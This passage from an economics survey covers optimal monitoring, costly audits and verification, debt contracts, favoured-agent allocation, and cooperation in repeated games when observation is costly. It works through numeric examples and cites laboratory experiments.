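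Wong (2022), in *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, asked how an employer should monitor a long-term worker when the wage is fixed, dismissal is the only threat, and more precise monitoring costs more. The best policy is to watch for a fairly strong sign of shirking and dismiss the worker as soon as one appears. Over time, the employer switches to rarer but more reliable signs, because the job becomes more valuable to the worker the longer it lasts, so a smaller risk of losing it is enough to deter shirking. In this model, the employer knows that the worker is working, so every dismissed worker is innocent, but the threat of dismissal wouldn't work if the employer ignored the signs.

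Wong's model fits the observation that workers become less likely to leave or lose a job the longer they have had it. This is weak support, because the pattern has other possible explanations, such as poorly matched workers leaving early.

### When to look

So far the landlord has picked jobs to check at random, but the landlord often sees a result for free first and can use it to decide which jobs to check. Dye (1986), in *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies*, studied a principal who sees the agent's output and can then pay to learn more about what the agent did. In a variety of cases, the best policy is to investigate if and only if output falls below some critical level. Kim and Suh (1992), in *Conditional Monitoring Policy Under Moral Hazard*, let the principal choose how much to spend on each investigation, and found that if monitoring has diminishing returns, the principal should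 spend less as the outcome improves.

Suppose damp patches appear on 20% of walls with sealed joints and on 80% of walls with gaps. The landlord can withhold the wage only for proven bad work, not for damp alone. If the landlord checks only damp walls, a contractor who shirks is four times as likely to be checked as one who works. With c = 16, the landlord should check 62.5% of damp walls and pay a wage of 2. A shirker then gets caught half the time, and the total cost is 4, compared with 8 if the landlord checks walls at random. If damp were equally common on both kinds of wall, checking only damp walls would save nothing.

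It isn't always best to investigate poor results. *A Note on Economically Optimal Performance Evaluation and Control-Systems* (Young, 1986) argues for investigating very good results as well as very poor ones. A check is useful only if its finding could change the payment. If the landlord could refuse to pay for any damp wall, there would be no wage left to withhold after checking one, so only checks of dry walls could matter.

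*Optimal Monitoring Design* (Georgiadis and Szentes, 2020) studies a principal who starts with no information and can buy as much as they like. The principal watches a noisy record of the agent's work, pays for each unit of time spent watching, and can stop at any moment. The agent's score is how far the record is ahead of or behind what the principal would expect from the required effort. The agent's pay may depend on everything the principal has seen.

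Under the best policy, the principal watches until the score reaches either an upper or a lower threshold. The agent gets a base wage in both cases, plus a bonus if the score reaches the upper threshold. If the thresholds are 3 above and 1 below the starting point, an agent who makes the required effort gets the bonus one time in four, and the principal watches for 3 units of time on average.

Two payments are enough because, under the theorem's conditions, the principal does best to stop watching only at one low score and one high score. At any score between them, the principal could stop and pay a middling amount, or pay to watch a little longer and let the agent's pay depend on what happens next. Watching longer gives the agent a stronger incentive but costs money and makes the pay riskier, and under these conditions the stronger incentive is worth it. This may explain why so many real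 contracts consist of a salary and a single bonus, which earlier models produced only under special assumptions about the information.

The result requires that the principal can commit to the stopping rule and that each unit of information costs the same. The principal must also be free to decide whether to keep collecting evidence as it comes in. If the sample size were fixed in advance, the score could end at any value, and pay would vary continuously with it.

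The theorem also requires the agent to be sufficiently averse to risk. Economists often measure risk aversion with a coefficient that is 0 for someone who cares only about average pay and 1 for someone who values every doubling of pay equally. The theorem holds when this coefficient is above one-half. If it is lower, the principal can do almost as well as if effort were visible by promising an enormous bonus with a tiny probability.

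In simulations by Georgiadis and Szentes, a higher price of information led the principal to watch less and pay a larger bonus more often, but total spending on information still rose. Similarly, in the wage example, a higher c reduces q and raises both the wage and the spending on checks, √(ec).

They also considered a principal who first gets a free signal. This principal should buy more information only if the signal falls in a middle range, whereas in Dye's result the principal should buy it whenever the signal is poor. The difference may be partly because the principal in their model chooses how much to learn.

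### Contracts with a second opinion

*Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who gets a free first signal and can pay for a second opinion. For example, a client who buys AI-written code can compile it at almost no cost and can then pay an expert to read it. The contract states which first signals the client will follow up and what the client will pay after each result.

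They begin with a fixed rule, under which the principal either always or never follows up a given signal. Even a task worth more than the effort it takes can then be pointless to delegate. For example, if the effort costs 1, a check costs 1 and the work is worth 2, the principal gains nothing. This is the first row of the table above, where the total is 2.

Random follow-ups can be cheaper, but if the principal is free to pay more after a check than without one, there is no best contract, because a rarer check with a larger prize would always be cheaper still. In the wage example with c = 16, the landlord could check one job in 1,000 and pay 1,000 to a contractor who passes, and nothing to anyone else. The contractor would expect to earn 1 for good work, checks would cost 0.016 per job, and the total would be 1.016 instead of 8. This resembles Becker's rare checks and huge penalties, but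 with a prize in place of the penalty. Garbuz and colleagues note that such a contract would exceed any real budget and put off anyone even slightly averse to risk.

Two restrictions solve this problem. The first is that a check can never raise the payment, as in the wage example. The second is that the principal can't commit to a probability of checking, and so will check at random only if checking and not checking cost the same. In one example, the cheapest contract with a fixed rule costs 6.6. Random checks reduce this to 6.375 under the first restriction and 6.315 under the second.

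These savings are small, and in their computational experiments randomising did not seem to help at all when the agent had only two possible actions. That does not hold in general. In the wage example, where the agent can only work or shirk, random checks reduce the total from 17 to 8 if the landlord commits to the probability of checking. Without that commitment, the total stays at 17.

The best contract can also be hard to find. Garbuz and colleagues proved that finding the best contract with fixed rules is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. One of their proofs uses a case with many ways to cheat, each detectable only by following up one of two particular signals. The principal wants to follow up as few signals as possible while still being able to detect every way of cheating. This is as hard as placing the fewest guards at the junctions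 of a town so that every street has a guard on at least one end.

Computing the best contract is manageable when the agent has only a few possible actions, because the principal then never needs to follow up more than a few signals. It is also manageable when the second opinion is an independent draw from the same distribution as the first signal and better signals always point to costlier effort. Neither condition is enough alone. A landlord worried about three kinds of shortcut can therefore compute the best contract, but a buyer of complex work that can go wrong in thousands of ways may have to settle for a reasonable one.

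A principal concerned with safety may want both to reward good results and to inspect for dangerous methods. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) models a principal who chooses both each agent's share of the proceeds and the probability of a safety inspection. The two choices affect each other because a larger share gives the agent more to lose but also more reason to pursue results.

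### When only part of the work is easy to check

Most jobs involve several tasks, some much easier to check than others. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying for the easily checked tasks can therefore be a mistake, even when the principal can measure them perfectly. If a landlord can count finished walls but can't see the joints, paying contractors per wall gives them a reason to rush the joints.

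To get better joints, the landlord can either pay for quality, using whatever poor measure is available, or pay less for quantity, so that the contractor loses less income by taking time over the joints. In Holmström's account, the second method works best when the tasks compete directly for the agent's time. If quality is essential in such a case and cannot be measured at all, the best contract has no incentive for quantity either. The landlord then pays a fixed amount and relies on the contractor's willingness to do a certain amount of work anyway. According to Holmström, this helps explain why most employees are on fixed pay. Firms can also shape people's work through rules and job design.

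Agents may also raise their measured performance without doing any useful work. Wells Fargo gave its branch managers strong incentives to sell more products to existing customers, and measured their performance daily. As the targets got tighter, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties, and thousands of employees lost their jobs or resigned. In Atlanta, where schools were under pressure to raise test scores, an investigation found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test and 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers.

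Holmström chose these cases because they ended in scandal, so they show that strong incentives can go badly wrong, but not how often they do. US kidney transplant regulation is a more systematic example. *Optimal Costly Oversight with Investment and Cream-Skimming* (Akin and Heumann, 2026) describes how the regulator flagged transplant centres from 2007 to 2019 if their patients' survival rates fell below a threshold. A flagged centre faced a rigorous review and could lose its contract with Medicare, the public health insurance programme.

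This is close to Dye's policy of investigating only poor results. The scheme improved outcomes, particularly at the weakest centres. But centres could also raise their survival rates by taking high-risk patients off the waiting list and turning down high-risk kidneys, and studies found that they did both. The regulator ended the scheme in 2019, partly for this reason and partly because of its cost.

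Akin and Heumann then worked out the best flagging policy for a regulator who sees only the average survival rate. It never flags centres that are good enough to begin with, because getting them to invest a little more would mean flagging all the weaker centres more often. Even under this policy, the weaker centres turn patients away and the stronger ones invest too little.

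## Verifying what an agent reports

An agent often knows a fact that the principal needs, such as the profit of a business or the number of patients a new clinic would treat. The principal can accept the agent's report or pay c to find out the truth. Economists call this *costly state verification*. The fact is already settled when the agent reports it, so the principal has to guard against a false report rather than the poor work of the hidden-action model.

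Townsend (1979) introduced the idea in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* to explain why many contracts ignore information that seems relevant. A bond, for example, pays the same after a good year as after an excellent one, and many insurance policies pay nothing for small losses.

### Why debt pays a fixed sum

Suppose an investor puts £38,000 into a café. The profit will be £20,000, £60,000 or £100,000, each equally likely, and only the owner will see it. An audit costs the investor £8,000 and reveals the exact profit. The investor and the owner care only about their average income, and the investor needs to get back £38,000 on average after paying for audits.

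The investor could ask for a share of the profit, but would then have to audit every report except the highest, because the owner could otherwise save money by under-reporting. The share would have to be about 72%, and the owner would keep £16,700 on average.

Townsend's reasoning leads to a cheaper contract:

- Without an audit, the owner must pay the same amount whatever the profit. If two unaudited reports led to different payments, the owner would always make the cheaper one.
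- With an audit, the owner must pay less than this fixed amount. Otherwise the owner would pay the fixed amount and avoid the audit.
- The fixed amount must be more than £20,000, since the investor needs more than that on average. An owner who made only £20,000 can't pay it, so the investor has to audit in that case. Auditing higher profits as well would only add to the cost.

The result is a debt. The owner promises £51,000 and pays it if the profit is £60,000 or £100,000. If the owner defaults, the investor audits the café and takes the whole profit. The investor gets £51,000 two times in three and £12,000 after the audit one time in three, for an average of £38,000. The owner now keeps £19,300 on average, because the investor audits only a third of the time.

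In Townsend's model the agent dislikes risk, so the contract also serves as insurance. He proved, under two assumptions about the cost of verification, that the principal should verify only outcomes below some cutoff. If the cost is fixed and the principal doesn't mind risk, the agent keeps the same amount after every verified outcome, and the principal may have to pay the agent after a very bad one. In an insurance policy, the cutoff becomes a deductible, since the customer claims only for losses above a certain size.

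He offered this as a theory of closely held firms, whose insiders know much more than outside investors, and not of all corporate finance.

### Random audits and rebates

The investor doesn't need to audit every default. An owner who made £60,000 and claims to have made £20,000 keeps £40,000 if not audited and loses everything if audited. Suppose the investor audits only 75% of defaults and lowers the debt to £50,000. An owner with £60,000 then keeps £10,000 by reporting honestly and averages the same by lying, since the lie lets him keep £40,000 a quarter of the time. The investor still gets £38,000, and the owner's average income rises to £20,000.

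Townsend showed in an example with two outcomes that random audits can leave both sides better off, and called this "a major criticism of the deterministic scheme".

In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) studied random audits more generally. Their principal could be a tax authority, a manager or a band of brigands demanding tribute from a village. For each report, the principal sets a payment, the probability of an audit, and a different payment that applies if the audit finds the agent honest. An agent caught lying loses everything. In one example, the agent has 1, 2 or 3 units of wealth and an audit costs 1. The table gives the scheme that brings in the most revenue after audit costs, if the principal can't pay the agent.

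| Wealth reported | Share of agents | Probability of an audit (q) | Payment without an audit | Payment after an honest report is audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50% | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| **2** | 25% | 20% | 2 | 0 |
| **3** | 25% | 0% | 2.2 | – |

An agent with 3 units keeps 0.8 by telling the truth. If it claims to have 2, it keeps more when it isn't audited but has a 20% chance of being audited and losing everything, so it also keeps 0.8 on average. Claiming to have 1 gives the same average. The scheme brings in 1.1 per agent after audit costs, compared with 1 for the best debt contract.

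Audits become less likely as reported wealth rises, and the principal never audits the highest report, because nobody gains by overstating their wealth. In any efficient scheme that involves some auditing, the poorest agents lose everything they have.

The rebate for honest agents with 2 units makes lying less attractive. An agent with 3 units who claims to have 2 will never receive the rebate, since an audit would expose the lie. That agent therefore cares only about the payment due without an audit. The principal can raise this payment to discourage richer agents from claiming to have 2, and return the extra money to honest agents through the rebate.

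If the principal can pay rewards as well as rebates, even rarer audits are enough. The principal could audit only 1% of reports of 2 and pay 47.5 to each agent who passes. This combines rare checks with huge prizes, as in the previous section, but here it raises revenue only from 1.1 to about 1.124, and no reward, however large, can raise it to 1.125.

Border and Sobel assumed that agents don't mind risk. If agents do mind it, rebates still help, but making the payments with and without an audit as different as possible usually costs too much. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png found that a best scheme exists even without a cap on rewards if agents care little enough about very large rewards.

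When an agent reports every year, the principal also has to decide when to start auditing. In *Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance*, taxpayers start with a low income and move permanently to a high income at a random time. The best policy runs in cycles, in which the tax authority does no audits at first and starts auditing at random only after a taxpayer has reported a low income for long enough.

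### Auditing reports that everyone knows are honest

Under these schemes nobody lies, so the principal knows in advance what every audit will find. In the example, auditing a report of 2 means paying 1 for the audit and giving up a payment of 2, only to confirm what the principal already believed. Without commitment, the principal would skip the audit, and agents who expected this would lie. Debt has a milder form of the same problem. A lender who believes the café made only £20,000 would rather take the money than spend £8,000 to confirm it.

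Border and Sobel also considered a principal who can commit to a probability of auditing but not to leaving the agent anything after an audit. Villagers, for example, might doubt that brigands who search a house will leave without taking anything. Rebates are then impossible, and a principal who wants as much revenue as possible can do no better than always auditing some reports and never auditing others. In the example, the principal goes back to a debt contract and collects 1 instead of 1.1. So real debt contracts may be simple partly because commitment is weak, and not only because audits are costly.

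One remedy is to delegate the auditing. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989) showed in *Delegation as Commitment* that a government can do as well as under full commitment if it puts a manager in charge of tax audits and gives that manager a simple incentive scheme based on publicly observable totals.

### Choosing between candidates without payments

Verification can also help a principal decide who should get something. Suppose a government can build a clinic in town A or town B. The clinic's value to the government in each town is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1 million, and only that town knows it. Each town wants the clinic whatever its value. A study costing £80,000 would reveal the clinic's value in one town. The government doesn't want to charge for the clinic, because it is meant to serve the poor.

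Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, proved that the best policy in such cases is to have a *favoured agent*. If the government favours town A, it gives A the clinic without a check unless B claims a value above £400,000. If B does, the government studies whichever town made the higher claim and builds the clinic there if the claim is true.

The government is indifferent about doing the study when B's value is exactly £400,000. Giving the clinic to A unchecked is worth £500,000 on average. Giving it to the better of the two towns is worth £580,000 on average, but the study costs £80,000. If B's value is higher, the study is worth more than it costs. In general, when values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the other agent has to report more than √(2c) to justify a check that costs c.

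Neither town can gain by lying. If B's value is below £400,000, B could win with a false claim only if it were higher than A's, and the government would then check it. A's report makes no difference unless B reports a value above the threshold, and in that case A can win only by passing a check.

This policy is worth £608,000 on average after the cost of studies, compared with £587,000 for always checking the higher claim and £500,000 for choosing a town at random. The favoured-agent policy saves money on studies, but 8% of the time it gives the clinic to A when B would have been better.

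If the candidates differ, the principal should tend to favour one who is expensive to check, who is likely to be good, or whose value is fairly certain. Being favoured always helps a candidate, but the chance of winning can still be small. In one example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, the favoured candidate wins only slightly more than 1% of the time, because the rival costs almost nothing to check and nearly always clears the threshold.

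The policy still depends on a commitment to carry out the studies, since both towns tell the truth and each study only confirms a claim. The proof also assumes that checks are perfect and that the candidates' values are independent.

### Accepting, inspecting or searching alone

A principal may also ask an expert to recommend one of several options. The expert knows how good each option is, but may prefer a different one from the principal and exaggerate its quality. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) models a principal who knows only how likely each option is to be good, and can pay to inspect any of them. The principal can also accept an option without inspecting it, or ignore the expert and search alone. Before consulting the expert, the principal commits to a rule for responding to what the expert says.

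Suppose a buyer can buy one of 100 plots of land. Each has a 1% chance of being worth £100,000 more than its price, and is otherwise worth exactly its price. Surveying a plot costs £1,000 and brings in £1,000 on average, so the buyer gains nothing on average by searching alone. The buyer's best option is to buy a plot without surveying it, for an average gain of £1,000.

Now suppose an expert can see the value of every plot. The buyer asks the expert to propose one, surveys it, and buys it only if it is good. The chance that at least one plot is good is 63%, so the buyer gains about £63,000 on average, even if the expert has quite different tastes. The expert has no reason to propose a bad plot, because the survey would expose it. But if a survey costs more than any plot could be worth, it is better to buy without one.

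Hajiaghayi and colleagues proved that if consulting the expert is free, choosing the better of these two methods achieves at least a third of what the best possible rule would. This guarantee holds whatever the expert prefers, and the principal doesn't need to know those preferences.

In the proof, let A be the average value of the best option chosen without inspection. Let B be the average value of the option the principal would pick if they could see everything, minus the cost of one inspection. No rule can guarantee more than A + B against every possible expert. Choosing without inspection gains A. Asking for a proposal and inspecting it gains at least half of B, if the principal announces a suitable minimum value in advance. This gain can fall short of B because the expert will propose their own favourite among the acceptable options, which may not be the principal's. Since A + B is at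 most three times the larger of A and B/2, the better method gains at least a third of A + B.

If every option costs the same to inspect, a related method guarantees half. A fee for consulting the expert weakens the guarantee of a third. A fee of a quarter of B, for example, reduces it to a quarter. For some moderately large fees, no such guarantee is known.

A third is the worst case, and the buyer of land does much better. That share is measured against the best possible rule, rather than against the larger amount the principal would gain by seeing every option for free. Hajiaghayi and colleagues showed that no rule can always secure a fixed share of that larger amount.

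### Experts who have to produce the evidence

The expert in that model already knows the answer, but many experts have to work to find it. A visa officer, for example, has to read an application carefully to learn whether the applicant qualifies, and may be inclined to reject certain applicants regardless of the evidence. The employer then has to worry about both laziness and bias. In *Trust with Evidence*, Ahmadzadeh (2026) studied such a relationship over many periods. The officer's wage is fixed, but the employer can pay to check the evidence behind a decision, lighten the officer's workload or dismiss the officer.

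If the officer is unbiased, the employer needs to check often enough that

qδU = e

where e is the cost of the effort and U is what the job is worth to the officer from the next period on, after passing a check. With e = 1 and δ = 0.9, the employer has to check 22% of decisions if U is 5, but only 11% if U is 10.

The employer can't raise the wage, but can raise U by promising the officer an easier time later. Suppose the officer may slack off after passing ten checks. That promise makes the job more valuable to the officer before each of the ten, so the employer can check less often throughout, but bears the cost of the slacking only once. Ahmadzadeh calls this "snowballing" and found that the employer should eventually allow some slacking, even if checks are very cheap and mistakes very harmful. If checks are cheap, though, the officer has to pass many first, and the employer's net gain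 from the promise is tiny.

An employer with a biased officer needs to check both approvals and rejections at first, to make sure the officer reads the files. As the officer passes checks and has more to lose, the employer can concentrate on checking the decisions the officer is biased towards.

If the bias is strong compared with the cost of effort, the employer eventually dismisses even an officer who has always been honest. When an officer likes rejecting people, each unchecked rejection counts slightly against them, and a long enough run of unchecked rejections gets them dismissed. As in Wong's model, the employer punishes an innocent person because the threat of dismissal wouldn't work otherwise.

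An employer who could commit would sometimes reward the officer by letting them stop working for good while still drawing the wage. Without commitment, that promise isn't credible, because the employer would rather dismiss an idle officer than keep paying them. The employer can then offer only a lighter workload, with some real work still to come.

In Ahmadzadeh's model, cheaper checks keep the officer working for longer. *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (2025) describes a case where they have the opposite effect. An administrator funds agencies, some of which always spend the money as agreed, while others do so only when it suits them. The administrator stops auditing an agency once the probability that it is reliable reaches 1 − c/b, where c is the cost of an audit and b is its value if the agency would otherwise divert the money.

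Suppose b is 10 and half of the agencies are reliable. If an audit costs 2, the administrator stops auditing at 80% confidence. One clean audit raises confidence from 50% to 80% only if the opportunistic agencies comply 25% of the time. If they complied more often, a clean result would be weaker evidence of reliability. If the cost falls to 1, the administrator keeps auditing until 90% confidence, and the opportunistic agencies comply only 11% of the time. The administrator still benefits, because audits are cheaper and fewer opportunistic agencies later receive money without audits.

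## Cooperation in repeated games when observation is costly

The two workshops in the prisoner's dilemma swap crates of parts every month. Suppose a poor part looks like a good one until it fails in a customer's machine, so neither workshop can tell from this month's profit what the other sent. Each workshop can pay c to test the parts it receives, and its partner never learns whether it did.

Payoffs are scaled so that each workshop gets 1 in a month when both send good parts and 0 when both send poor ones. If a workshop sends poor parts to one that sends good parts, the first gets 1 + g and the second gets −ℓ. Most of the examples below use g = 0.5.

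When everyone can observe every move for free, a *folk theorem* applies: sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Whether this result still holds when observation is costly depends on how often the players need to observe each other and whether they have any reason to.

### How rarely patient players need to look

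Suppose each workshop has a machine that opens an incoming crate with probability q and charges the workshop c, so neither workshop can skip a check. If a machine ever finds poor parts, both workshops send poor parts from then on.

Cheating once gains g. With probability q, it also costs the cheat all future cooperation, which is worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, or δ/(1 − δ) in total. Ignoring the cost of the checks, cheating doesn't pay if

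q ≥ g(1 − δ)/δ

With g = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, q must be at least 2.6%, or about one month in 38. The same rate deters a workshop that would cheat every month, because each time it cheats and isn't caught, it faces the same choice again.

If δ rises to 0.99, a checking rate q of 0.5% is enough. Patient players lose more when cooperation ends, so a smaller chance of detection deters them. As δ approaches 1, average spending on checks, qc, falls towards zero regardless of c, so patient players can bear a very high cost per check.

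A high c does matter at any given δ, because it makes cooperation itself less valuable. A month of cooperation is worth only 1 − qc after paying for checks, so the condition becomes q(1 − qc) ≥ g(1 − δ)/δ. If c is at least one-half, the left side is never more than 1/(4c), and the scheme works only if

δ ≥ 4gc/(1 + 4gc)

The table applies this to g = 0.5.

| Cost of a check (c) | Lowest δ at which the scheme works | Lowest q if δ = 0.99 | Average monthly spending on checks if δ = 0.99 |
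|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.51% | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.952 | 0.53% | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.988 | 0.70% | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.995 | No rate works | – |

Even if a check costs 40 times the monthly value of cooperation, workshops with a discount factor δ of 0.99 keep 72% of the gains. But δ also has to reflect the chance that the trade stops. If one of the workshops has a 2% chance of closing each month, δ is at most 0.98, and the scheme fails when a check costs more than 24.5 times the monthly value of cooperation.

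### Why nobody looks

Without the machines, each workshop has to choose to open the crate. Suppose both follow *grim trigger*: they send good parts until they see poor ones, and then send poor parts forever. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2008), in *The folk theorem for repeated games with observation costs*, point out that this kind of threat gives nobody a reason to pay for information. It unravels as follows:

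1. Each workshop expects good parts in the first month, because grim trigger prescribes them.
2. Opening the crate would cost c and only confirm this. The partner can't see whether anyone opened it, so looking wouldn't influence the partner either. Neither workshop looks.
3. A workshop that sends poor parts therefore gains g and risks nothing.
4. Both workshops send poor parts.

The principal in the previous section had the same problem with auditing reports that everyone knew were honest. It is harder to solve here because neither workshop can commit to checking the other, and neither would notice if the other stopped checking.

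Free clues about a partner's behavior don't easily solve the problem of costly observation. One workshop might hear a crate rattle and suspect poor parts, but its partner doesn't know what it heard. If the workshop retaliates, the partner can't tell that a punishment has begun, so the two can't coordinate one.

A more promising idea is to make the contents of the crate uncertain. Suppose each workshop sends poor parts in a random 5% of months. Opening a crate would now reveal something, but still nobody looks. A workshop is willing to randomise only if good and poor parts are equally good choices for it, and under this plan that has to be true every month, whatever has happened before. So it could do equally well by sending poor parts every month and never opening a crate. Nothing it found in a crate would let it do better, so looking isn't worth c.

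Costly information is worth acquiring only if it can change what the player should do next. There must therefore be times when a workshop strictly prefers to send good parts. But if its partner knows that this is one of those times, the partner has no reason to check the parts.

In an earlier paper, *Repeated games with observation costs* (2003), the same three economists had shown how players can cooperate when observation costs are small. They gave the players a third action, which is worth choosing only if the partner chooses it too. Players randomize between the two ordinary actions while they cooperate and use the third as a punishment. A player who didn't observe the partner's action then doesn't know whether to switch to the third, and a wrong guess lowers their payoff. This fails with only two actions, because sending poor parts is a best reply during both cooperation and punishment.

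### Announcing what one saw

If the players can talk, they can test each other's knowledge. Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2003), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring*, use announcements to do this. For two players, the procedure is:

1. Divide time into segments of K rounds.
2. In each segment, each player secretly picks one random round in which to look, and two random rounds in which to do the opposite of what the plan prescribes.
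3. At the end of the segment, both players announce at the same moment when they looked, what they saw and when they switched.
4. If the announcements contradict each other, both players cheat forever. Otherwise they start a new segment.

A player who never looked but claims to have seen cooperation in some round is wrong with probability 2/K. A player who cheats in an extra round and hides it is caught with probability 1/K, the chance that the partner looked in that round. These chances are small in a long segment, but they are enough to deter a patient player, just as a small q is. Each player looks once per segment, so the average cost per round is c/K.

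To make the players willing to pick their rounds at random, the plan for the next segment also compensates each player for the cost of looking and switching, so that no round is better than any other. This compensation is why there are two switches. With only one, a player who happened to see it would know that the partner had cooperated in every other round. That player could then safely claim to have looked in the first round, when a cost counts most, and collect more compensation.

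A simpler rule would have each player look with a small probability in every round. Ben-Porath and Kahneman rejected it because the players would need compensation after every look, and a long run of looks would require more compensation than the game's payoffs could provide.

In their example, g and ℓ are both 1, and K must be larger than (c + 12)/λ, where λ is the share of the gains from cooperation that the players are willing to give up. If λ is 10%, a segment has to last more than 150 rounds when c is 3, and more than 420 when c is 30. The first case requires a δ above 0.9999 according to the inequality in their proof. A lower δ may be enough, because the proof assumes that even someone who cheats throughout a segment has only a 1/K chance of getting caught.

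The procedure also works if players get clues about their partner's actions without monitoring, but the clues must never be conclusive. Otherwise a player could wait for a round in which a clue proved what the partner had done, and report on that round without monitoring.

### Looking when a public draw says so

Firms that collude on prices can't safely make announcements, because antitrust authorities look for evidence of explicit communication. In a related model by Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, players who get only private information need communication to cooperate. Miyagawa and colleagues showed that players don't need it if they can buy an accurate look, however expensive. Their players use their moves as messages, and coordinate through random events that everyone can see, such as the last digits of a stock index. For the workshops,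 there are three types of month:

- **Cooperation.** Each workshop sends good parts, with a small chance of poor ones. Once the crates have arrived, a public draw tells both workshops whether to look, and the answer is usually no. If they look and find poor parts, a punishment follows with a probability that exactly cancels the gain from sending them.
- **Examination.** If no punishment follows a look, another draw picks a workshop to prove that it looked. It answers with its next crate, for example by sending good parts if the partner's last crate was good and poor parts if it was poor. A workshop that didn't look has to guess.
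- **Report.** The partner judges that answer from a free, noisy clue, such as a rattle. It won't pay to open the crate, because it already knows what the right answer is and expects to get it. It then approves or disapproves through its own next crate, which the examined workshop opens. Approval slightly improves the examined workshop's terms in the next cooperation phase, and disapproval slightly worsens them.

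The first draw has to come after the workshops have sent their crates, since they would otherwise cheat in the months without a check. Because the draw rarely requires a check, a cooperation phase lasts a long time, and a slight change in its terms adds up to more than the cost of a check, c. If c rises, the workshops can make checks rarer and phases longer. This works only if they care enough about the distant months in which they get the better terms, so a higher c requires a higher discount factor, δ.

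### Cooperating without always looking

The players in these two procedures have to cheat now and then so that there is something to find out. Hino (2020), in *A folk theorem in infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with small observation cost*, had them randomise over whether to look instead:

1. In the first month, a workshop sends poor parts with a small probability. Otherwise it sends good parts and almost always opens the partner's crate.
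2. A workshop that sent good parts and saw good parts sends good parts again the next month. It almost always looks again.
3. A workshop that sent poor parts, saw poor parts or skipped a look sends poor parts from then on.

Suppose workshop A saw good parts last month. It still can't be sure of getting them this month, because B may have skipped its own check and so stopped cooperating. A can find out only by opening the crate. Hino set the chance of skipping so that checking and not checking are equally good. Cooperation eventually breaks down, but so late that the breakdown hardly reduces the players' discounted payoffs.

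The basic version works only if δ is slightly above g/(1 + g), which is one-third when g is 0.5. More patient players can split their relationship into many games and play them in turn, so that the next round of each game is far away. But they still look in nearly every round, so patience doesn't reduce the cost of looking, and the theorem covers only small costs.

Hino's proof covers only extremely small monitoring costs. If g is 0.5, ℓ is 0.4 and the players accept a loss of 10%, the proof allows a cost of about 7 trillionths of what a round of cooperation is worth. The true limit may be much higher, since Hino only needed to show that some positive cost works.

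The table compares the theorems. All of them require that nobody can see whether a player looked and that δ is close enough to 1. "Almost any outcome" means almost any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could hold them to.

| | Cost of a look | Other assumptions | What patient players can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Porath and Kahneman | Any finite cost | Announcements and a public draw | Almost any outcome |
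| Miyagawa and colleagues | Any finite cost | Public draws and free, noisy clues that depend on what each player does | Almost any outcome |
| Hino, without a public draw | Small | Two-player prisoner's dilemma with g > ℓ > 0 and g − ℓ < 1 | Nearly full cooperation by both |
| Hino, with a public draw before looking | Small | The same | Almost any outcome |

The first two theorems cover games with any finite number of players and actions, provided the players' payoffs can vary independently of one another.

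### Do people reach these equilibria?

These theorems prove that cooperative equilibria exist, but cheating forever and never checking is also an equilibrium, however patient the workshops are. The theorems give no reason to expect cooperation rather than cheating.

The cooperative equilibria are also complicated. Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, charged players for each state their strategy tracks and found that any positive charge rules out some payoffs that players could otherwise sustain. Their players don't pay to observe each other, but complexity seems at least as strong an objection to a strategy with examinations and reports. The procedures also require players to be exactly indifferent between looking and not looking, so a player with even a slight private reason to prefer one would stop randomising as prescribed.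 Simpler strategies have problems too. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) found that a monitoring cost weakens tit-for-tat's effect on cooperation when strategies spread by imitation.

*Facing the Grim Truth* reports that many people in the laboratory always defect, even when grim trigger could sustain cooperation. But subjects in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* sustained cooperation even when each got only a private, noisy signal of what the other had done.

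In *Trust, but verify?* (Goeschl and Jarke, 2014), 152 subjects played a 12-round game in fixed pairs. One player could trust the other, who could reward or exploit that trust. In one version, the first player had to pay to learn what the second had done, and the second never found out whether the first had looked. Looking cost a third of what the first player gained when trust was rewarded.

Subjects trusted their partners 71% of the time in this version, compared with 64% when they learned the outcome automatically. The difference was not statistically significant. They paid to see the outcome after only 47% of their trusting moves, mostly in the early rounds. When looking was free, they looked every time.

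None of the theorems applies to this game. The subjects knew when it would end, so players who care only about money, and know this about each other, should not trust at all. The subjects presumably cooperated partly because some people reward trust anyway. So people can cooperate when observation is costly without following any of these elaborate procedures, but this experiment isn't evidence that they would find one if the temptation were greater.

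Announcements are supposed to help by making it harder to hide a failure to look. Drouvelis, Jarke-Neuert and Lohse (2021), in *Should transparency be (in-)transparent?*, tested a more direct method, in which one player could see afterwards whether the other had looked. Players chose high effort 72% of the time when looks were visible and 58% when they were hidden, a difference just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.056). The researchers' explanation is that looking identifies a partner as someone who returns cooperation. But the difference was at least as large when a computer decided who looked, so that a look revealed nothing about the partner.

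Even a small cost can stop people from passing on what they know. In *Endogenous monitoring through voluntary reporting in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, Kamei and Nesterov put subjects in groups of eight and gave them a new random partner each round, with a 95% chance of another round. Mutual cooperation earned each player 25 points, and cheating a cooperator earned 30. Subjects saw their partner's move for free and could report it to that partner's next partner. They did so 72% of the time when reporting was free, but only 21% of the time when it cost one point, worth less than a penny. With the one-point cost, cooperation was not significantly higher than without any reporting.

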